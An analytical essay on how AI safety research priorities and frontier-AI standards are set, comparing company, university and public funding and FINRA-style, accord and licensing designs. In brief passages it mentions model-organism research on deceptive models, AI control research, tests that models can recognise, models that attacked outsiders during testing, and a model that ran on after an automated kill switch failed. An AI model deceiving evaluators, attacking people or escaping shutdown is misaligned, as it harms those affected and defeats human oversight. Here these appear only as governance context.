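Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for a company to study a safety topic: its reputation, regulation, and the usefulness of its products. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies had a commercial reason to improve it. Companies have reasons to avoid research on "model organisms", small models that researchers make deceptive in order to study deception. This work may alarm the public, encourage regulation, and make a company liable for a danger it demonstrably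 knew about. Yet Anthropic's researchers pioneered it, so commercial incentives can't fully explain which topics companies study.

In a larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of an OpenAI language model, they classified 1,178 of 9,439 papers as safety and reliability research. They divided credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

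By this measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities', so the companies' choice of topics probably influences what other researchers study.

Strauss and colleagues criticise the companies for neglecting what happens after people start using a model. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight risk areas and found them in about 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The shares below are their counts divided by each group's total output.

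| Risk area | Share of company papers | Share of university papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Finance | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising, hiring and other commercial uses | 0.3% | 0.4% |
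| Copyright | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Medical uses and misinformation account for the whole gap between companies and universities. The other six areas make up about 3.5% of company papers and 3.2% of university papers. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, and accuracy is also the problem that paying customers are most likely to notice.

Universities also published little on persuasion or auditing, even though they don't sell chatbots, which suggests that commercial motives are only part of the problem. A university researcher who wants to study how people use a chatbot may have no data. Strauss and colleagues propose giving vetted academics limited samples of companies' usage records and giving accredited auditors more, with legal protection for companies that share them.

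The keyword search is crude and would miss a paper about emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, unless the title or abstract used a word on the list. The results also depend on what counts as safety research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found two largely separate literatures, one on the dangers of advanced systems and one on present harms such as bias. It put homophily, the tendency for links to stay within one camp, at 83.1%. A survey of either camp alone could therefore produce a very different list of neglected topics.

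### Whether sponsors choose convenient questions

Health research has a longer record of industry funding. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies of how sponsors affect what researchers investigate. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour research on products and activities it can sell. Seven used internal documents showing that companies tried to steer whole fields towards topics that supported their legal and policy positions.

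The evidence on AI is weaker because it consists only of topic counts. The many papers on human feedback and accuracy fit the pattern from health research. Interpretability, the topic of almost a quarter of the papers that Delaney and colleagues collected, fits less well because its commercial benefits are less immediate. None of this shows that company research is wrong, though even an honest study can leave a more important question unanswered.

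Companies can reply that only they can study unreleased models. This is a good argument for some questions, such as how well AI systems oversee other AI systems inside the companies that develop them, which outsiders can't check without access. But it is at least as good an argument for giving outsiders access as for letting companies choose the questions, and UK AISI already tests some models before release.

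Much research doesn't need the newest model. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can improve interpretability techniques on smaller ones. Open models are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026). With task length doubling every four months, that is roughly one to three doublings. This lag could matter a great deal for a test of cyber capability but hardly at all for a method of reading a model's internal numbers.

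Control research shows that outsiders can also change what companies take seriously. Redwood Research, a non-profit, developed it with philanthropic funding. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would do more of it if outsiders showed it was promising. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) report in *Expert Survey* that Google DeepMind and staff at UK AISI had endorsed the approach by 2025.

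### How a survey turns opinions into a ranking

In the same report, O'Brien and colleagues tried to rank research topics directly by surveying researchers. They did the survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that also produced the study of the 80 company papers. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical topics, and 53 took part. Respondents chose the fields they knew and scored topics from 1 to 5 on two questions.

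Importance meant whether solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
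|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 |
| Analysing the mathematics of optimisation | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 76 |

Access control, which limits who can reach a model and how, scored the same on importance as evaluating deception. It ranked 41 places lower because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A government prepared to spend $500 million on security engineering would therefore need a different ranking. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for topics like access control.

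Six of the survey's top ten topics were about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities, a subject that accounted for only a small share of the companies' papers. But small changes in who answered could have altered the order. The top topic's importance score came from three people, who all gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 2, its importance score would have fallen to 4.25 and its promise score to 18.06, moving it from first place to joint eighth.

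The choice of experts had an even larger effect on which topics were ranked at all. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose papers they had cited in their own list of topics. About half of the respondents who gave their background were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government. Twenty-nine topics, including every topic under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability, went unranked because too few respondents rated them, not because they were rated poorly. One of these was auditing mechanisms, which a public body would need to enforce almost any safety standard.

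*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society about AI security, and published separate rankings for importance and cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance, and a free online collection of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Because the rankings are separate, a government with a large budget and a small charity can both use the survey without accepting one formula for combining them.

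Specifications for high-quality red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the report's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells this service, and its researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. The authors disclosed this, and RAND, a research organisation, had independent reviewers check whether the method or the recommendations favoured the companies involved. The recommendation may well be right, since people who attack AI systems for a living know what a good specification needs, but they would also benefit if governments made such testing routine.

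*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a larger group, 272 experts, about the severity of risks, who was vulnerable to them and who should be responsible for them. It did not cover how tractable each risk was, so its results can help a government decide which risks to worry about but don't show where more research funding would do the most good.

### How the Singapore Consensus was written

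Singapore's government has organised two meetings to agree on a global research agenda, in April 2025 and May 2026. Before the second, the organisers drew up a draft from existing research proposals, including those in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 29 governments. They sent the draft to a steering committee and all the participants, then revised it over several rounds of comments. The final text came out in July 2026.

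A public body convened the process, but companies helped write the agenda. The more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei, and from UK AISI and the EU's AI Office. A representative of the Frontier Model Forum sat on the steering committee with academics and a Singaporean official.

The contributors agreed on the need for harder cyber tests, studies that measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker with biological weapons, and evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. For the first time, they also gave a separate section to societal resilience, which means preparing for failures that prevention misses.

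Companies and countries that compete on AI were able to agree on the Singapore Consensus partly because it focuses on "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing research. This approach probably speeds up agreement, but it may also give less attention to research that would help the public but hurt a company, such as a study that could force it to withdraw a profitable product. The text also has no budget and does not rank its priorities, so a funder who can afford only a few projects still has to decide which matter most.

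### How Britain chose 60 projects

UK AISI's Alignment Project has a budget, and its grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, lists two priority questions. One is how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, which is the control problem on which Delaney and colleagues found no company papers. The other is how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

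The project opened for applications on 30 July 2025. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards in February 2026, so about one application in thirteen succeeded. One award went to the non-profit LawZero to develop an AI system that explains its reasoning in ordinary language. Another went to economists at Yale and MIT who are studying how rules and incentives could keep an AI system under control.

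According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, staff first judged whether a proposal was relevant, feasible and innovative, whether anyone could act on the results, and whether the team could deliver. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with an assigned expert. A panel that did not include those experts made the final assessment.

The total came to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division were also partners, along with philanthropists and the Canadian and Australian governments. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects were chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. But the Alignment Project's rules allow each funder to score applications by its own criteria, so a company could still favour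 some projects over others, even though UK AISI wrote the questions.

Public money can also be unreliable. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of grants that summer. By August, UK AISI's website for *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

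### A British programme that changed course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, put £59 million into an AI safety programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* described the programme in 2025 as aiming "to develop the safety standards we need". Researchers would write a mathematical model of the setting in which an AI system works and specify what the system must and must not do. Software would then check a proof that the system met the specification.

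A proof could make a standard much easier to check, because an inspector could verify it without trusting the developer. But a proof covers only what the specification and the model of the world include. A power grid controller proven to keep the voltage within limits might still fail during a kind of storm that wasn't in the model.

In June 2025 ARIA was looking for a single team to lead the machine-learning side of its Safeguarded AI programme, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). ARIA later turned away from its original plan for that side and expanded its work on the mathematical tools. It is now moving towards practical applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

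The change may be sensible, since a funder should stop following a plan that no longer looks promising. But it makes a general safety standard seem further away. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, describes the original goal as showing that frontier AI could deliver economic impact in safety-critical fields. So a public funder can also choose questions partly for their commercial value.

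### Comparing public money with company research

The US government spends far more on AI research, but mostly with broader aims. The National Science Foundation invests more than $700 million a year, according to its *Super Intelligence*, which emphasises new discoveries, the workforce and American competitiveness. CAISI's $15 million for 2026 is around 2% of that.

| Source | Amount | What it pays for |
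|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | First round, including money from companies and philanthropists |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | The whole programme |
| UK AISI's systemic safety grants | At most £4 million | 20 grants of up to £200,000, announced in April 2025 |
| Open Philanthropy | About $12 million | Technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024 |
| National Science Foundation | More than $700 million a year | AI research of all kinds |

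The figure for Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, comes from Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and details of the systemic safety grants come from UK AISI. The amounts cover different periods, so the table gives only a rough idea of scale. Still, the Alignment Project's first round was worth about three times what Open Philanthropy had spent on similar work in a year.

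The table has no row for company safety research because the studies of company research counted papers and citations, not money. A spending figure would also depend heavily on how the company defines safety research. If it spends $50 million on human feedback that makes its chatbot both safer and more popular, it could reasonably count all of that money or almost none. Without a shared definition, nobody can say with much confidence whether companies or governments spend more on safety.

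### From a public question to a standard

A government can set a research question that leads directly to a standard, as NIST did with its competition for a new cipher. AI has no equally clear example yet. The closest may be UK AISI's Inspect, but it is shared software, not a written standard. The finished AI standards mostly cover management and risk processes, so they had little need for new test methods.

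It is also too early to judge the Alignment Project by this measure. Suppose one of its projects takes 18 months from February 2026 to produce a working test. If an agency writes the standard as quickly as NIST wrote its generative AI profile, the standard will be ready around May 2028. If writing it takes as long as ISO/IEC 42001 did, it will be ready around August 2030. Neither estimate includes time for a second team to check that the test works.

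For some harms, the main delay is in putting research into practice. The Singapore Consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It describes the science of preventing AI-generated sexual images of children as comparatively mature, and says the main obstacles are insufficient standardisation and adoption, and safeguards that users can easily remove. Safeguards that are harder to remove still need research, but a public body could start now on standards for filtering training data and detecting such images.

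## Laws and proposals that divide the work between public bodies and industry

Several laws and proposals from 2025 and 2026 split the work of writing standards, testing models and enforcing the results between governments and companies. In most of them, companies supply much of the expertise and money. The laws and proposals differ mainly in whether a public body approves the rules and whether anyone outside the company can stop a release.

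### How FINRA works

American proposals most often cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. It is private and funded by its members, but it works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

FINRA membership is compulsory in practice because the Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business, whereas a company that leaves a voluntary AI programme can carry on as before.

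FINRA needs SEC approval for most new rules. The SEC publishes each proposal for comment and has 45 days to approve it, reject it or begin a longer review. With extensions, a decision on a contested rule can take 240 days. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it would double twice in that time. FINRA can introduce some changes, such as new fees, as soon as it files them. An AI body could use a similar exception to replace test questions that have become too easy.

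When FINRA's enforcement staff accuse a firm of breaking a rule, a panel hears the case. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. Penalties range from fines to expulsion. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body with legal power to block releases might face the same objection, so it would need a public agency able to review its decisions within days.

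FINRA's powers do not guarantee good inspections. In 2009 a committee of its own board found that examiners had missed chances to investigate a multibillion-dollar fraud run by the financier Allen Stanford.

### A FINRA for AI, with and without the government

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the US once the process had been shown to work.

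Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to the article, which Claims Journal republished as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the new regulator would report to the SEC, and both Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set safety standards. Banks have more reason than AI developers to want a strict cyber test because they suffer directly from cyberattacks, but they have no such special reason to care about biological weapons.

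AI companies had their own reasons to like the plan. Anthropic and OpenAI had both said that the government's recent interventions, such as the export controls on Mythos and Fable, were excessive. A regulator with published rules would at least tell them in advance what the government wanted. But the plan did not settle which tests the regulator would require, who would fund it, or what the SEC would do.

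The plan then stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it publicly, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began talks before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for such cooperation on 12 September. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) described a plan to launch a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would operate without government oversight.

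An aggregator claimed in October that the authority had launched, but there is no first-hand confirmation. According to the most detailed reports, a working group was still considering candidates for chief executive.

The authority would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. 李 adds that the working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, how it would divide the work with the US testing centre CAISI, or who could join. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had not set out its enforcement powers either. The plan so far copies FINRA's private drafting of rules, but not the compulsory membership and public supervision that make those rules binding.

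### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
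2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord asks auditors to assess only whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If a company intends to halt a release only when its model can take over a simulated corporate network in more than half of attempts, an honest auditor could confirm that the company follows this rule without asking whether the rule is too lax. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which could eventually cover whether such rules are strict enough. But Business Standard's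 *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each agreed on 3 December to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the month. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they will aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same day. The standards would be ready about four months after the companies signed, faster than any of the government-ordered standards, but each company can write its own minimum.

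The accord is not legally enforceable, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading business practices, might act against a company that breaks a public promise. Cato sees this as a way to combine flexibility with enforcement, but asks who would decide whether controls are "robust". Because that term is vague, a case over weak controls would be harder to win than one against a company that promised to hire an auditor and did not.

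The table compares the three plans with FINRA.

| | FINRA | Treasury-backed plan | Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law | Undecided | Undecided | Six volunteers |
| Public approval of rules | SEC | SEC role undecided | None | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Undecided | Not set out | None, though the FTC might act |
| Appeals | Internal council, SEC, courts | Undecided | Not set out | None |
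| Funding | Members | Undecided, with Hassabis favouring industry | Not set out | Each company bears its own costs |

Even in a well-designed version, each of the few leading developers would probably supply a large share of the budget and experts, a problem FINRA does not have. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose authors include the NSA's former chief AI officer and NIST's former chief AI adviser, proposes that only neutral, non-industry funds pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. This would prevent a developer from threatening to withdraw funds over a strict threshold, but governments or charities would have to replace the money.

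### Licensing private verifiers

A government can also decide how much risk it will allow and license private regulators to check that companies stay within that limit. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants and requires AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government audits them and can withdraw their licences.

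For example, the government might cap how much a model may improve a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen. One regulator could run trials with novices, while another could rely on safeguards and continuous monitoring. Either could change its method within weeks without asking the legislature, and the government would still control the cap. This resembles the economists' solution of letting the better-informed side choose within a cap.

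The government would have difficulty knowing which regulators are good. It can judge a regulator by results if failures are common, but AI catastrophes should be rare. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a 0.1% chance. Over five years, the worse regulator would have a 95% chance of seeing no catastrophes, compared with 99.5% for the better one. The government would therefore have to examine the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise that licensing was supposed to make unnecessary.

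Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised by the government, would certify developers. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their customers' misuse of a model. This protection would give companies a strong reason to join, but it would also weaken their incentive to prevent misuse, because victims could not sue them for the harm. If the certifier is lax, victims could end up worse off than with no certification.

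The version of California's SB 813 that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by them. Enrolment is a weaker safeguard than a licence if the agency does not test an auditor's competence first. Lawmakers later amended both bills, so the final texts may differ on these points.

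Verifiers also need common criteria. Appia, a project that OpenAI supports, plans to turn international standards into specifications that outside assessors can apply. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the aim as clearer and more reusable evidence. If the project succeeds, a developer could change verifiers without starting again, and a public body could compare different verifiers' findings. But verifiers would still lack the science needed to measure dangerous capabilities.

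### California makes companies keep their own promises

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, lets companies decide what goes into their safety frameworks but makes the frameworks binding. It applies in full to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons for the change within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

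The rule on changes addresses the complaint that outsiders could not tell why xAI had dropped its capability thresholds. It still allows a company to weaken its framework if the company gives its reasons.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how California should implement SB 53. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too quickly for lawmakers to know which precise rules would work. Companies choose and disclose their practices, and public bodies verify their claims. California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and which incident reports need urgent attention.

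The quality of a framework depends most on its level of detail. The state can verify almost nothing in a framework that promises "appropriate testing". One that lists every test and setting is easy to check, but it might oblige a company to keep running a test that its models have learned to recognise. California could require detail on thresholds and results while letting companies change their methods if they explain why, though the Carnegie report acknowledges that some such questions remain open. The report also recommends that the state increase the supply of evaluators and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

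The careers of the report's contributors show how small the pool of experts is. According to the report's disclosures, one writer has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California agency that receives incident reports, and Ball, who was on its advisory group, to OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge between government and industry, but they also give people who advise on regulation a reason to stay on good terms with future employers.

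SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress turn SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 into federal law and then bar states from making their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have one set of rules instead of many. But if the federal law proved too weak, California could no longer pass stronger rules of its own, and Congress has so far acted much more slowly than the states. On 18 September Newsom gave an expert group two months to recommend how to strengthen SB 53.

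### NIST writes the rules and others audit

Senator Maria Cantwell, then the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, published a framework on 7 October that gives much more of the work to public bodies. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, NIST would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would verify before release that developers had met the federal safeguards. Developers would have to give testers the access they need.

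This would solve the accord's problem with lax internal rules, because auditors would check models against a public standard. NIST would need longer to write that standard than it did to write its generative AI profile, because companies could ignore the profile's suggestions but would fight binding limits, probably in court as well as in public comments. Cantwell's framework also needs an act of Congress, and senators had left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI bill.

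Governments abroad have tried to secure similar promises without a law. In November Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain joined ten companies in the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports that the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong. The signatories will also develop common technical standards. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

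The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles launched with the leading developers on 4 December, are further from being a standard. Under one principle, developers and the businesses that use their models should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles were not designed to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

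### Would shared standards protect the public or the leading companies?

Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned of "moat digging". Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Gomez accepts the need for guardrails but disputes who should write them. Cohere signed the Paris call, which fits that position.

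A large company can gain from a strict test even if the test does little for safety, because the cost takes a larger share of smaller competitors' revenue. If testing a model costs $5 million, it takes 0.025% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. In a related accusation, more than 1,000 people signed a November statement that Anthropic had "lobbied [lawmakers] for self-serving regulation", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. The Center led the statement, so it is a party to this dispute.

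Exempting small companies answers part of the objection, and SB 53 does this with its revenue threshold. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a small company could build or modify a model with serious cyber capabilities. A capability threshold would be more accurate, though someone would have to pay for the first test of whether a model crosses it. Public funding for that test would spare new companies the expense.

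Companies may also need a narrower antitrust exemption than Amodei suggests. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 already reduces the antitrust risk for American standards bodies that use open, balanced procedures, decide by consensus and allow appeals, but it does not protect the firms that take part. A body of three companies would have to admit outsiders to qualify, and the extra participants would probably slow it down. Agreeing on a test is also easier to defend than agreeing to delay products, because a joint delay directly reduces competition. The case for an exemption is therefore stronger for pauses, and a public agency could supervise each one, much as the SEC supervises FINRA.

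### Developers who choose their auditor

Cato regards the freedom to choose an unlicensed auditor as an advantage of the accord, because government licensing can be slow and restrictive. This concern is serious because there are so few competent evaluators. If a licensing office took a year to approve its first applicants, models would go without outside checks for that year. But the Gujarat experiment showed the risk of letting plants choose and pay their own inspectors, and the accord recreates that arrangement.

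Licensing helps keep a verifier honest only if the verifier fears losing its licence. Suppose a verifier expects to earn $3 million from a client, and failing the client's model carries a 50% risk that the client will leave. Failing the model then costs the verifier $1.5 million on average. If its licence is worth $10 million, the verifier does better by being honest only when a false pass carries more than a 15% chance of losing the licence.

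Repeating 20% of audits would make leniency unprofitable if a repeat always exposed a false pass. If honest testers often disagree, so that repeats expose only half of the false passes, the chance of catching one falls to 10% and leniency becomes profitable. The government could repeat more audits or choose which verifier audits each company. Choosing the verifier would remove most of the $1.5 million that honesty costs a verifier, and it would work even if the tests remained imprecise. It would also end the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark wanted, although verifiers could still compete for licences.

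Developers could instead test one another's models. Fladgate reports that Elon Musk proposed this for unreleased models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial ones. Rivals have the skill and motive to find flaws, as the teams in NIST's cipher competition did. But two companies that test each other repeatedly may become less rigorous, and an outsider would need to see the full results to notice.

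### Weak agencies and political pressure

Public supervision achieves little if the supervisor cannot understand the tests. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chris Fall left CAISI in July, leaving it without a permanent director. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, expertise has moved increasingly into private companies, and evaluators currently get access one release at a time, on terms the companies choose. A private body with industry money could pay higher salaries, but it would not help the government much if the government still lacked people able to challenge its findings, as the FAA lacked people able to challenge Boeing.

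A smaller public body can cope if it only sets thresholds, repeats some tests and sanctions failures, while private testers do the routine work. INPO and the nuclear regulator divide their work somewhat like this. Access to models guaranteed by law, as in Cantwell's framework, would matter as much as extra staff. Voluntary access can easily end, as when Anthropic decided not to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI.

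Politics also affects standards under private control. The White House decided when the three companies should seek agreement among themselves, and it set the dates for the accord. Cato warns that the accord leaves the executive free to choose its sanctions, including export controls, with little need to justify them. Companies therefore have good reason to want limits on government power written into law, with published criteria and a right of appeal. The SEC's process gives brokers both, but it would protect AI developers from sudden political decisions only to the extent that the SEC was independent of the president.

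### One model under six designs

Suppose a developer's model takes over a simulated corporate network in 5% of attempts. The developer's own framework allows up to 10%, while a hypothetical public limit allows only 1%.

| Design | Who sets the limit | Who tests | Who pays | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis' plan | The standards body, under federal oversight | The body, with public agencies | Mostly industry | The body or its overseer, once review becomes compulsory |
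| Standards Authority | The authority | Undecided | Not set out | Not set out |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer, while its auditor checks the controls | The developer | The developer |
| Licensed verifier (Hadfield and Clark) | The government | A verifier the developer chooses | The developer | The verifier or the government |
| SB 53 | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
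| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Government and independent experts | Not specified | Not specified, though audits come before release |

The model could go on sale under the accord and SB 53, because 5% is within the developer's own limit. If it scored 12%, SB 53 would let California seek to fine the developer for breaking its own framework, while under the accord the board committee would have to make sure the developer fixed the problem. Under the licensing design, a competent verifier would fail the model at 5%, but a lenient one might allow too few attempts to reveal the danger. Under Cantwell's framework, the developer would fail the audit, but a statute would still have to specify who could order it to delay the release. The government might use export controls in an emergency under any of these designs.

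Much of what the table describes is untested. No FINRA-style body has reviewed a frontier model, the accord's first deadlines have not passed, and licensed verification has no public record on frontier models. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. The auditor's incentives are the best-tested part, and that evidence comes from factories. Kumari reported in November, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that companies still do much of the testing themselves.

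A power to stop releases would also have come too late for the incidents of July, when models attacked outsiders during testing. The accord covers training, and SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using models internally. Hassabis' 30-day review and Cantwell's pre-release audits would catch such problems only if somebody also monitored models earlier, which Cantwell's continuous testing might do. Whoever monitors the models needs a reliable way to intervene. Fladgate reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September, and that the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.
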